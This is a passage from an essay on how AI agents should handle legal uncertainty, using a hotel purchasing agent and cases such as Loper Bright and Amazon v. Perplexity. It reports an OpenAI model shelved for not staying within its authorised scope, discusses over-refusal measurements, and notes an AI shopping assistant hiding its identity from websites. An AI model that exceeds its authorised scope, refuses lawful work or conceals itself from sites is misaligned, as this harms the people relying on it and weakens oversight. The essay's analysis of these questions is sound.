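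A precedent reaches beyond the parties to the case. When a state's highest court decides what "delivery" means in a sales contract, the state's lower courts have to apply that ruling to other people's contracts. Any court that heard the hotel's dispute would follow the ruling, so the agent should treat the point as settled. If the agent thinks the ruling is badly reasoned, the owner can argue that on appeal, but she can't act as if she had already won.

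The agent still has to work out what the earlier court decided. Suppose the court held that a boiler's "delivery" included its installation because the seller had charged for installing it. If the hotel paid only for the air conditioners and hired its own installer, the agent can fairly conclude that the precedent doesn't cover its case. But a capable model can find some difference between any two cases, so the agent should check that the difference bears on the court's reasons, as the installation charge does and the boiler's color does not.

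Judges also make remarks that aren't needed to decide the case, which lawyers call dicta. For example, the court in the boiler case might add that the same would hold for goods the buyer installs himself, even though the case involved no such goods and probably nobody had argued the point. The remark wouldn't be binding, but it may be good evidence of how that court would rule, especially if the judges discussed the matter at length.

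Courts can also contradict one another. The agent should first ask which ruling binds the court that would hear the dispute. A federal appeals court's decision binds trial courts only in its own region, called a circuit. If the courts of three circuits allowed the handyman to tighten mountings but the hotel's own circuit forbade it, the agent would have to follow the hotel's circuit. When California's appeal courts conflict, a trial judge there has to choose between them, so the agent must again predict what the judge would decide. Agreement among courts elsewhere is then useful evidence, but it adds little to a single ruling if those courts copied one another's reasoning.

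A hotel chain with buildings in two circuits could follow each circuit's law locally or the stricter circuit's law everywhere. Both options are lawful, so the agent should let the chain choose.

### When a regulator has spoken

American courts have argued for decades about how much weight to give a regulator's reading of the law. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a Texas meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on call in the plant's fire hall. The official who administered the federal wage law thought this time should count as work, except for the hours spent sleeping and eating. The Supreme Court held that his view did not bind judges but deserved weight for the knowledge behind it, depending on how thoroughly he had considered the question, how well he had reasoned and whether he had been consistent. This approach is now called Skidmore deference.

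Courts went further from 1984 under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. Judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, even if they preferred another reading. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now use independent judgment about what a statute means, though they may still consult the agency's view as *Skidmore* allows. If Congress has given the agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "reasonable" limits, courts must respect that discretion and check that the agency stays within its bounds. The ruling also left in place earlier decisions made under *Chevron*.

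A different rule applies when an agency interprets its own regulation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a Vietnam veteran disputed how the Department of Veterans Affairs read the word "relevant" in its rules on reopening benefit claims. The Supreme Court kept deference to such readings, but only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after a court has tried every ordinary tool of interpretation, and the agency's reading is reasonable. The reading must also be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise and reflect considered judgment, so one that its lawyers adopted for the lawsuit doesn't qualify. *Loper Bright* was about statutes and did not overrule *Kisor*.

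*Loper Bright* moved power from agencies to courts, not to the businesses that agencies regulate, so it doesn't let the hotel's agent ignore the regulator's website and use its own judgment about "service". A judge can overrule the regulator's reading, but if the agent rejects it, the hotel may be fined and have to pay a lawyer to contest the fine.

The regulator's reading also affects what a court is likely to decide. A judge may well find the website page persuasive if a 40-page study of refrigerant leaks supports it, but probably won't if it is one unexplained line that contradicts the regulator's leaflet from two years earlier. The agent can therefore use the *Skidmore* factors to forecast a judge's decision, even though the Court addressed them to judges.

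The agent should also consider whether the regulator's reading is stricter or more lenient than its own. Here it is stricter, and a licensed technician costs perhaps $90, so the agent should book one unless the owner wants to contest the reading. If the regulator's reading were more lenient, the hotel would want to know whether it could safely rely on it. Three years after *Skidmore*, Congress gave employers a defence to certain wage claims if they had followed the administrator's written interpretation in good faith, even if a court later rejected that interpretation. Many statutes have no such defence, and an informal web page offers less protection than a formal ruling the hotel has requested.

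Canadian courts give regulators more room. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that judges should normally ask only whether an official's reading of a statute was reasonable. Judges decide the meaning themselves in a few situations, such as when the question is constitutional or the legislature has provided for an appeal to the courts. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies. Canada gives citizenship to nearly everyone born there, but not to the children of diplomats or of any other "employee in Canada of a foreign government". An official decided that spies were such employees and cancelled his citizenship. The court found her decision unreasonable because she had overlooked strong signs that the exception covers only people with diplomatic immunity.

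Reasonableness review therefore places real limits on regulators, but it still changes what an agent should do about "service". If the regulator's reading is defensible but the agent's is better, a US court should reject the regulator's reading. A Canadian court would usually let it stand, so an agent that relied on its own reading there would usually lose.

### May an operator choose the reading?

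An agent has much less reason to defer to an operator's reading of the law than to a regulator's. Kolt and colleagues argue for using law to guide AI systems because law is, ideally, made through transparent and publicly accountable processes, and the people who write system prompts are not elected. But a business has authority over its own affairs, and an agent that reopened every legal decision its operator had made would be useless.

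Desai and Riedl quote the Restatement's definition of an agent as someone who acts "subject to the principal's right of control". Section 8.09 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires an agent to comply with all lawful instructions from the principal and anyone the principal has designated. This rule is clear enough when the owner asks for white units instead of grey ones, but it doesn't specify who decides whether an instruction is lawful when the law is in doubt.

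Under Rule 5.2(b) of the American Bar Association's model rules, a junior lawyer does not break the rules by following a supervisor's "reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty". According to the official comment, this is because somebody has to decide an arguable question, and normally the supervisor does. If a question has only one reasonable answer, both lawyers have the same duty.

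The lawyers' rule doesn't automatically carry over to AI agents, for two reasons. It covers only questions of professional duty, such as whether two clients' interests conflict. And the supervisor is a lawyer who can lose her licence over a bad decision, whereas an operator's instruction may come from a product manager who never consulted a lawyer. An operator that wants its agents to follow its readings should name someone who has considered each reading and is accountable for it.

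Soldiers who follow orders get more leniency. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime under orders can escape punishment if he had a legal duty to obey and didn't know the order was unlawful, and if the order wasn't manifestly unlawful. The best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order comes from an Israeli court, which said that something like a black flag flies over it. The case concerned border police who shot dozens of villagers in 1956 as they returned home to Kafr Qasim. The villagers hadn't heard about a new curfew.

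An agent should refuse an illegal order even if the illegality becomes clear only after some reading. The law is lenient with soldiers who obey orders that are not obviously illegal, because they may have seconds to decide, know little law and face punishment for disobedience. An agent can read the statute and the leading cases before it acts, and it does not face a court-martial for refusing.

I think the best test for operators is close to the lawyers' rule: an operator may choose among arguable readings but may not impose an untenable one. A reading is arguable if a competent lawyer who wasn't being paid to defend it could still accept it. These are some instructions the hotel's agent might receive:

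| Operator's instruction | Status | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reject faulty goods within 14 days, even if the contract allows 30 | Stricter than the contract | Follow it, but warn the owner before she loses a valid claim |
| Count the 30 days from installation | Arguable if no court has ruled | Follow it if the owner accepts the risk |
| Treat all repairs by hotel staff as exempt from the licensing law | Untenable if the statute has no such exemption | Refuse to apply it |
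| Treat software as a human visitor, so that a ban on "automated" price collection doesn't apply | Untenable | Refuse to apply it |

Refusing the exemption for hotel staff leaves open whether the handyman may tighten the mountings, because the agent's narrower reading of "service" is still arguable. The owner can choose to rely on that reading once she knows what the regulator's website says.

The owner should make this choice because the hotel would pay the fine, and an operator shouldn't take risks with somebody else's legal position. The operator may reasonably decide questions about its own legal exposure, such as whether its software may visit a supplier's website at all. On questions about the hotel's contracts and licences, the operator can set a cautious default, but the owner should decide whether to adopt a less cautious reading.

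### The operator who keeps asking

A dishonest operator could satisfy this test by seeking legal opinions until it gets one it likes. Suppose it wants its agents to copy prices from websites whose terms forbid this, and honest lawyers would call the practice lawful only 20% of the time. If it consults ten of them independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. It can then put a favorable opinion in the system prompt and leave out the rest. Consulting ten law firms would be expensive, but the operator could ask a legal chatbot ten times for almost nothing, rephrasing the question each time.

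The agent therefore learns little from a favourable opinion unless it knows how many opinions the operator asked for. It should assess the argument, and decide whether the question is arguable before it sees which answer the operator wants. It can also borrow the conditions in *Kisor* and ask whether the reading is the operator's official position, whether somebody with relevant expertise considered it, and whether the operator adopted it only after a supplier complained. Finally, it can check whether the operator reads the same words the same way when that costs it money. If the operator's own terms forbid "automated" copying and it enforces them against rivals' software, it can hardly claim that the word doesn't cover its agents.

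These checks won't catch an operator that has selfish motives but a respectable argument. Profiting from a reading doesn't make it untenable, and human clients often choose the more convenient of two arguable readings.

The harm comes from picking the convenient reading every time. Suppose an operator does this on ten separate legal questions, and each convenient reading has a 40% chance of being correct. Each choice looks defensible, but the operator should expect to be wrong on six of the ten. An agent that judges one instruction at a time can't see this pattern. Somebody has to review the operator's readings together, and an operator that shops for advice is unlikely to offer them for review.

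It would help if operators used their less well-supported readings only where the people affected can see and challenge them. US tax law takes a similar approach to disclosure. It penalises paid tax preparers who take a position without "substantial authority", but it generally accepts a weaker "reasonable basis" if the return discloses the position. Tax lawyers often take substantial authority to mean roughly a 40% chance of success, and reasonable basis roughly 20%.

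### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers have to tell their models how to interpret the documents that govern them, because these documents are as open-textured as any statute. OpenAI governs its models with the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need to understand human intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions, so that they can judge situations their instructions don't address. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

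In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples give more than enough reasons for the right answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A lawyer would make the same complaint about precedents in which every argument favoured the winning side.

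The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told models to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions. It ranked instructions in a chain of command, with fixed "root" rules at the top, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, developers' instructions and users' instructions. It said a model should not let lower-ranking content influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. It also said a model should reject the argument that a certain interpretation of the Spec would show why it ought to comply.

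That version put the duty to operate within applicable law at the system level, so developers and users could not override it. Combined with the ban on lower-level influence, this might mean that an operator can't choose between arguable readings of a statute, because doing so would tell the model how a higher-ranking rule applies. I doubt that OpenAI intended this. The ban makes sense for the Spec's own text, which OpenAI wrote and can clarify, but a hotel's lawyer may understand the licensing statute better than the model does. An operator can also change the legal position by supplying a fact, such as that a supplier has given written permission to copy its prices. The agent then needs to judge whether to believe the operator, which isn't a question of interpretation.

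The same version forbade models from enforcing the law, for instance by whistleblowing on their own initiative. An agent that finds an operator's reading untenable should therefore decline the task and explain why, but not report the operator to the regulator.

The version of Anthropic's constitution published in January 2026 covers interpretation more directly. Where the document needs interpreting, Claude should choose the reading that makes it most coherent, in light of its wording and Anthropic's explanations and broader intentions. This resembles Dworkin's approach to statutes more than Scalia's. Claude should treat an operator roughly like a fairly trusted employer and follow unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. But operators may not have Claude take part in clearly illegal actions against users, such as unlawful data collection or discrimination.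 The word "clearly" leaves operators some room on arguable questions, much as the lawyers' rule does. Requiring a legitimate business reason rules out less than requiring an arguable legal reading, though, because an operator can have a good business reason for copying prices without any legal argument for doing so.

### When the government reads the law for itself

A government agency that misreads the law often has less to fear from regulators and courts than other operators usually do. *Law-Following AI* points out that immunity doctrines protect officials and the state from many lawsuits, so the threat of later liability is a weak safeguard. It also warns that AI agents working for government might be more likely than human employees to carry out unlawful orders. It proposes requiring proof, before deployment, that such an agent follows the law. Whether that requirement helps depends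 on who decides what the agent should treat as the law.

In February 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14215 declared that the President and the Attorney General provide authoritative interpretations of law for the executive branch, and that their opinions bind all its employees in their official duties. Under the order, no employee may present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States without authorisation.

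There is a respectable case for following the President's reading of the law. A government can't function if every tax inspector applies her own definition of income, and the President answers to voters. Replacing his reading with a language model's would in practice give a veto to the company that trained the model. The order covers employees, and software isn't an employee, but the order would achieve little if officials could avoid it by delegating their work to an agent.

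But if an agent had to treat the President's reading of the law as correct in every case, "obey the law" and "obey the President" would be the same instruction whenever he had given a reading. The agent could no longer refuse an unlawful order once somebody had attached a legal opinion to it.

Presidents can also choose the legal advice that suits them. In 2011, the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on "hostilities" ran out while American forces were helping to bomb Libya without approval from Congress. According to the *New York Times*, the Pentagon's general counsel and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions normally bind the executive branch, thought the bombing counted as hostilities. The White House counsel and the State Department's legal adviser thought it didn't, and President Obama adopted their view. No court was likely to rule on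 the question, so his reading was final in practice.

The test for operators is a reasonable starting point for an agent working for the government. The agent should follow the executive's official reading on arguable questions, since the executive has the authority to settle them internally. It should refuse an untenable reading, whoever signed it. If a court has ruled against the government in the case at hand, the judgment binds the government, and an opinion from the Attorney General can't release the agent from it.

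The executive would usually call its reading arguable, and on Libya that would have been plausible, since senior lawyers disagreed in good faith. An agent that defers to any arguable reading would therefore have had to go along with the bombing. A more demanding standard seems right when an act uses force or can't be undone. An agent that processes benefit claims can apply a doubtful official reading, because a court can order repayment later. An agent that selects people for detention should act only on a reading it judges sound, and otherwise pass the decision to a human official, who can still give the order in her own name. This preserves the executive's authority and keeps a person answerable for its use.

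Passing the decision to an official works only while the government employs enough people to carry out the orders that its agents decline. It also leaves open who checks the agent's judgment of which readings are untenable. If the executive sets the standard for that judgment, a President could have his own contested readings built into the agent as plain law before any dispute arises. If the developer sets it, a private company decides how far the government may go. Congress could write the standard into the statute that lets agencies use such agents and have an inspector outside the President's control test the agents against it, though the courts might then have to decide whether the Constitution allows such an inspector.

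## What should an agent do when a prohibition might or might not apply?

The hotel's agent is comparing prices for its next order, and one supplier lists its prices on its website. The supplier's terms prohibit "automated" collection, and computer-misuse law forbids access "without authorization". Suppose the agent has read the statute and the leading cases, nobody with authority has settled the question, and the agent still estimates a 20% chance that the visit would be illegal. It may be able to ask someone, but otherwise it has to decide whether to visit the site.

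Courts also face laws whose meaning is still in doubt after ordinary interpretation, and they must decide the case anyway. They therefore use default rules of interpretation to choose which reading prevails. An agent could use the same rules, but judges developed them to settle disputes after the fact, so the reason for a given rule may not apply to an agent that hasn't acted yet.

### The stolen aeroplane

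The defendant in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931) had taken a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. A federal statute punished anyone who knowingly took a stolen motor vehicle across state lines, and its definition included any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Holmes, held that this didn't cover aeroplanes, because ordinary people take "vehicle" to mean something that moves on land. Lawyers cite the case as an example of lenity, the rule that courts resolve genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

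One reason for lenity is that people deserve fair warning of what could get them punished. Holmes conceded that thieves seldom consult the wording of the law before they steal. An AI agent may well consult it, though, and if the wording is unclear, the agent can usually decline without losing much. It also won't be imprisoned under a reading it didn't expect. Fair warning is therefore a weak reason for an agent to go ahead when a prohibition might apply.

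A court can still punish the agent's principal. This worried the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in August 2026, when Amazon was trying to keep Perplexity's AI shopping assistant off its site. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) rejected Amazon's reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, partly on the basis of lenity. He pointed out that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity access the site. Lenity protects such a shopper once she is in court. Before then, her possible liability gives her agent a reason to be more careful than lenity requires, or at least to warn her.

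The other reason for lenity, that the legislature should decide what counts as a crime, applies better to AI agents. If every purchasing agent treated a doubtful statute as a ban, automated price comparison would largely disappear, though Congress may never have voted to forbid it. But agents that always chose the narrow reading could just as easily defeat a ban that Congress did enact. Respect for the legislature is therefore a good reason not to treat every possible ban as real, but it doesn't favour going ahead in every doubtful case.

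### Order forms, loiterers and car dealers

If a contract is ambiguous and nothing else resolves the doubt, courts may read it against the party that drafted it, a rule called contra proferentem. The drafter could have avoided the problem with clearer wording, and often had more bargaining power. If the supplier's printed form says "40 units" and the supplier delivers only the indoor halves of 40 split systems, the hotel should get the outdoor halves too under this rule.

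However, if the hotel's own agent wrote the clause allowing rejection "within 30 days of delivery", the rule resolves the doubt about "delivery" against the hotel. The reason for the rule applies at least as well to software as to people, because an agent can easily search its draft for ambiguities before anyone signs. An operator also drafts the instructions in its system prompt, so it seems fair to read an ambiguous instruction against the operator if the other reading would disadvantage the hotel.

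Some criminal laws are so vague that courts refuse to enforce them. California once required people who loitered or wandered the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when the police asked. Officers stopped Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck the law down, mainly because it let each officer decide what identification was good enough.

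An agent can't strike down a statute, and if it ignores one that seems too vague, it risks its principal's liberty. But the Court's concern about discretion also applies to agents. If an unelected operator had told thousands of agents to accept only photo identification as "credible and reliable", it would have supplied the definition that California's legislature left out.

Courts have often used the opposite default for statutes that protect people, such as wage and workplace-safety laws, and read them broadly. A narrow reading may leave the people the legislature wanted to help without protection. Judges have become more sceptical of this rule, partly because nearly every statute protects somebody. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2018), a case about overtime pay for service advisers at a car dealership, the Supreme Court gave the exemptions in federal wage law a "fair reading" rather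 than a narrow one. The reason for the rule still suits an agent well, because it depends on who a mistake would harm. Leaking refrigerant, for example, harms the handyman whether or not anyone had fair warning that he needed a licence.

These defaults can conflict. The CFAA protects computer owners, which favours a broad reading, but violating it can lead to prison, which favours a narrow one. The Ninth Circuit applies lenity to the statute even in civil cases because, as Smith explains, its words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. Unlike a court, an agent doesn't have to decide what the words mean for everyone, so it can consider what would happen if it guessed wrong in this case.

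### How much doubt is too much?

An agent that refrained whenever it had any doubt would hardly get anything done. Suppose an order involves 30 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of breaking some law, however minor. The chance that at least one step breaks a law is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, so an agent that insisted on near-certainty would never place the order.

O'Keefe and colleagues describe a law-following agent as one that avoids an "undue risk" of breaking the law. *Law-Following AI* supports letting agents take some legal risk because it can be hard to predict how a law applies to particular facts, and because legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. It leaves open how much risk is acceptable. O'Keefe and colleagues also note that people chafe at perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and warn that automated compliance could apply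 rarely enforced rules more aggressively than legislators intended.

At the other extreme, an agent could do anything the law doesn't clearly forbid. This gives principals the most freedom, and it may be right for choices that affect only them. But it gives the agent a reason to look for doubt, which a capable model can find in almost any statute. The agent would also treat a 40% chance of illegally emptying a stranger's bank account the same as a 40% chance of a parking offence, even though the first would do far more harm.

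A better default is to accept less doubt when more is at stake. Let p be the probability that the law forbids the act, B the benefit if the act is lawful, and H the harm if it is not. If refraining is worth zero, acting is worth (1 − p)B − pH on average. The agent should therefore act only if

p < B / (B + H)

The threshold is 50% if the harm equals the benefit and 10% if the harm is nine times the benefit. An agent that sees a 20% chance that its visit to the supplier's website is illegal may go ahead only if the harm would be less than four times the benefit.

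An operator should work out the threshold for all its agents together, not for a single visit, because agents that share a model and an operator tend to make the same choice. Suppose a price comparison saves a hotel $10 and costs the supplier $1 in server time. The threshold is then about 0.91. But if 10,000 agents do the same and together crash the supplier's site, at a cost of $900,000, the harm per visit is $90 and the threshold falls to 0.1.

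### Is the law then just a price?

H measures the harm to the people the law protects, not the penalty the agent might face. This is the reply to the obvious objection that the formula treats a prohibition as a fee, which an agent pays whenever a deal is good enough. Holmes's bad man does reason that way, because he counts only what he might have to pay. Suppose an illegal act would do $50,000 of damage, and the offender faces a 2% chance of a $5,000 fine. The bad man counts an expected cost of $100. An agent using the formula sets H at $50,000 and ignores both the fine and the odds of getting caught.

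The harm should also be of a kind the law is meant to prevent. In the English case of Gorris v Scott (1874), a shipowner failed to provide the pens the law required for animals on board, and the sea washed some sheep off the deck. The sheep's owner lost his claim because the law required pens to stop disease from spreading among animals, not to keep them from being washed overboard.

Amazon's complaints about AI shoppers need similar sorting. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon says that these agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and that Meta's assistant, Muse, appears to store customers' login details. (Meta says that Muse can't see passwords.) *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (Jones Day, 2026) reports that Perplexity responded to Amazon's lawsuit by accusing Amazon of trying to suppress a product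 that undermines its advertising and upselling. Stolen passwords belong in H, but lost advertising doesn't, because the purpose of a law against hacking isn't to make people look at adverts.

This answers only part of the objection. Suppose an act would benefit the hotel by $600 if it were lawful and cost a supplier $200 if it weren't. The threshold is 0.75, so an agent that was 70% sure the law forbade the act would do it anyway. That looks very much like breaking the law because it is profitable. A legislature that bans something has usually weighed the benefits already, and an agent has no authority to redo the calculation because it prefers another answer.

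The simplest remedy is to cap the threshold at 0.5. High stakes can then make the agent more careful, but they can't justify doing what it believes to be illegal. The law often has its own exceptions for emergencies, which lower p, so the cap is less of a problem in emergencies than it may seem.

### Does a price check need permission?

The CFAA forbids obtaining information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* describes the Court's approach as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that the test is whether someone may enter a system at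 all. The Court left open whether written terms alone can bar entry or whether that takes a technical barrier, such as a password.

In hiQ v LinkedIn (2022), the data company hiQ had copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit thought the CFAA probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can open without permission. But the trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

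Password-protected pages are harder. Power Ventures ran a service that gathered people's contacts from several social networks. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit held it liable under the CFAA for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter demanding that it stop, even though Facebook's users had given it permission. In March 2026, a trial judge relied on that decision to bar Perplexity's assistant from Amazon customers' accounts, though she had indicated that it was a close call. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, repeats an earlier description of her ruling as "a shockingly poor effort". Given the judge's hesitation and the sharp disagreement among lawyers, an honest agent should not put p near zero or one.

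The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban in August without deciding whether anyone had authorisation. Smith reasoned that the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person. Perplexity's browser runs on the shopper's own machine. The company's servers receive screenshots from the browser and send back instructions, but they never connect to Amazon's servers, so the shopper "accesses" Amazon. Smith added that Amazon's reading, even if reasonable, would be novel and far from the law's purpose of preventing hacking. He limited the ruling to the facts before the court and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

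In September, the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that, according to Constantin, relies on contract law instead of hacking law. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). On 1 December, she dismissed parts of the complaint but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

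The August ruling is less reassuring for the hotel than for Perplexity. If it is the user who accesses a website, the hotel, as the user, needs authorisation, and the court didn't say whether Amazon's shoppers had it. The result could also differ for a purchasing agent that runs on its operator's servers and connects to the supplier's site from there. Even then, the hotel might still be liable. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* cites Ryanair v Booking, where a court held that a company may be liable for directing someone else to break the CFAA.

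Suppose again that a price comparison would save the hotel $600 and that an unlawful visit would do the supplier $200 of harm. With invented estimates of p for the CFAA alone, the three defaults give these results:

| Prices the agent wants | p | Refrain when in doubt | Proceed unless clearly forbidden | Vary by stakes, capped at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a public page | 10% | Stays away | Collects them | Collects them |
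| Behind the hotel's own login | 35% | Stays away | Collects them | Collects them |
| Behind the login, after the supplier has told the hotel to stop | 60% | Stays away | Collects them | Stays away |

Without the cap, the third default would let the agent collect the prices in the last case too, since 60% is below 0.75.

But the agent also has to consider the supplier's terms, which plainly forbid automated collection. The hotel probably had to accept them to get a login, so the agent should not collect the prices behind the login, even before the supplier complains, although the hacking law might allow it. The terms are less likely to bind the hotel on the public page, because US courts often refuse to enforce terms that a visitor never had to accept.

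The supplier being unlikely to win a lawsuit is not a reason for the agent to reduce p. A private plaintiff under the CFAA has to show at least $5,000 of loss in a year, which one price check won't cause. That requirement limits who can sue, and the visit could be illegal even if the loss is smaller.

An agent can often reduce the doubt by identifying itself. A browser can send a website a short label, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software making the visit. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its site. Perplexity, however, chose not to send a label revealing its assistant. If the hotel's agent identifies itself and the supplier knowingly lets it in, the supplier will find it hard to argue later that the visit was unauthorised. If the supplier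 blocks it, the agent learns that it is not authorised and loses only the price comparison.

### Absolute limits and needless refusals

Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a short list of hard constraints that no argument or instruction can override, such as never helping to create biological weapons capable of mass casualties. These constraints apply only in flagrant cases, where Claude knows it would be doing something forbidden or thinks that quite likely. In less certain cases, Claude is meant to weigh the considerations and reach an overall judgment.

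The formula gives a very low threshold when H is mass death, but if slight suspicion triggered an absolute ban, Claude couldn't answer ordinary questions about virology. Claude can still decline a doubtful request when no absolute ban applies. The constitution says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one in a thousand, or one in a million, of the people asking could use them to harm others. In the formula, a threshold of one in a thousand means the harm is 999 times the benefit.

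Researchers measure needless caution by counting how often models refuse harmless requests. In Röttger and colleagues' *XSTest* (2023), Llama 2 refused more than a third of 250 safe questions, many of which only sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. By contrast, Anthropic reported in its 2025 system cards that its Claude 4 models refused well under 1% of harmless test requests.

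These tests are mostly about topics that sound alarming, so they reveal little about how an agent behaves when the law is in doubt. An operator could test that directly with acts that courts have already ruled on, provided the model doesn't remember the rulings. The test would have to count both lawful acts refused and unlawful acts carried out. Suppose one agent refuses 30 out of 100 lawful acts and carries out 5 out of 100 unlawful ones, while a stricter agent refuses 60 and carries out 1. If the harm of an unlawful act equals the benefit of a lawful one, the first agent's mistakes add up to a loss of 35 units and the stricter agent's to 61. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the losses are 75 and 69, so the stricter agent is slightly better. A low refusal rate is therefore a good sign only if unlawful acts do little harm relative to the benefit of lawful ones.

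All of this assumes that the agent respects limits it understands. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. That finding is equally consistent with a model that misread its limits and one that understood them and went ahead anyway. Clearer instructions or a lower threshold might help with misreading, but neither would stop a model that already recognises an act as off limits. A developer could investigate by asking the model, in a separate run, whether the act was within its scope. If it reliably answers no and still performs the act when given the task, it probably didn't misread its limits.

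## Whom can an agent ask before it acts?

The hotel's agent estimates a 20% chance that collecting prices from the supplier's website would be illegal. It can email the supplier to ask for permission instead of visiting the site without it or giving up. If the supplier agrees, the agent has authorisation and most of the doubt is removed. The hotel and the supplier can also agree in writing on what "delivery" means, since it is their contract.

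Asking the other side works only if they can change the legal position. Neither the owner nor the supplier can decide whether a handyman who tightens an air conditioner's mounting "services" it under the hypothetical licensing statute. The agent needs to put that question to a lawyer, a court or an official who answers questions in advance.

### Official answers

An advance ruling is an authority's answer, given before someone acts, about how the law applies to the plan they describe. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, lets any person or organization ask its staff for a no-action letter. If the staff agree, they reply that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts described. Both the request and the reply become public. Under a rule in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a requester can ask for temporary confidentiality. If the staff refuse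 confidentiality, the requester has 30 days to withdraw the request for a letter.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) demands much more. Under its *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025), a taxpayer who wants a private letter ruling must supply all the facts, the business reasons for the transaction and copies of the relevant contracts. The IRS strongly encourages taxpayers to discuss any authorities that count against them. It won't answer hypothetical questions or compare alternative plans. It also refuses to rule on frivolous claims, and its list of these includes the claim that wages are "not income". The imagined payroll agent that adopted this theory could have checked the list first. The standard fee for a ruling is $43,700, according to the accounting firm RSM, with reduced fees of $3,450 and $9,775 for some small organisations.

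The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law, charges nothing for an advisory opinion. The FTC's *Guidance From Staff of the Bureau of Competition’s Health Care Division* explains that any person, partnership or corporation under its jurisdiction may request one on something it actually plans to do. The request must include all the material facts, and the Commission publishes it with the names of those involved. A requester generally can't withdraw just because it expects an unfavourable answer. The IRS, by contrast, warns taxpayers before ruling against them and lets them withdraw. Published letter rulings therefore probably make the IRS look more generous than it is, and an agent that learned tax law from them would pick up the same bias.

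In the European Union, an importer can ask a customs authority which tariff code, and so which duty, applies to a product. According to the European Commission's *European Binding Tariff Information (EBTI)*, the decision binds every EU customs administration and the business that asked for it. Finnish Customs issues these decisions free of charge, but only for planned imports and exports.

The table compares these routes with two private ones. The IRS waiting times come from Jones Day's *IRS Updates Fast-Track Program for Certain Corporate Tax Rulings* (2023), and the tariff ruling waiting times come from the European Commission (2019).

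| Route | Usual wait | Whom the answer binds | How it can lose its force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC no-action letter | No fixed period | Nobody, strictly speaking | The staff change their position |
| IRS letter ruling | Often six months or more; 12 weeks for some corporate questions | The IRS, towards this taxpayer | The IRS revokes it or the law changes |
| FTC Commission opinion | Typically at least several months | The Commission, if the requester relied on it in good faith | The Commission rescinds it and notifies the requester |
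| FTC staff opinion | The same | Nobody | The Commission rescinds it and may then sue |
| EU tariff ruling | 120 days from acceptance, sometimes longer | EU customs authorities and the holder | It expires after three years, or earlier if the law changes |
| Declaratory judgment | Months or years | The parties | A higher court reverses it |
| Lawyer's opinion | Hours to weeks | Nobody | The lawyer revises it |

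A lawyer will advise anyone who can pay, normally in confidence, so the owner can describe an embarrassing plan without making it public. The owner can also stop the work at any time.

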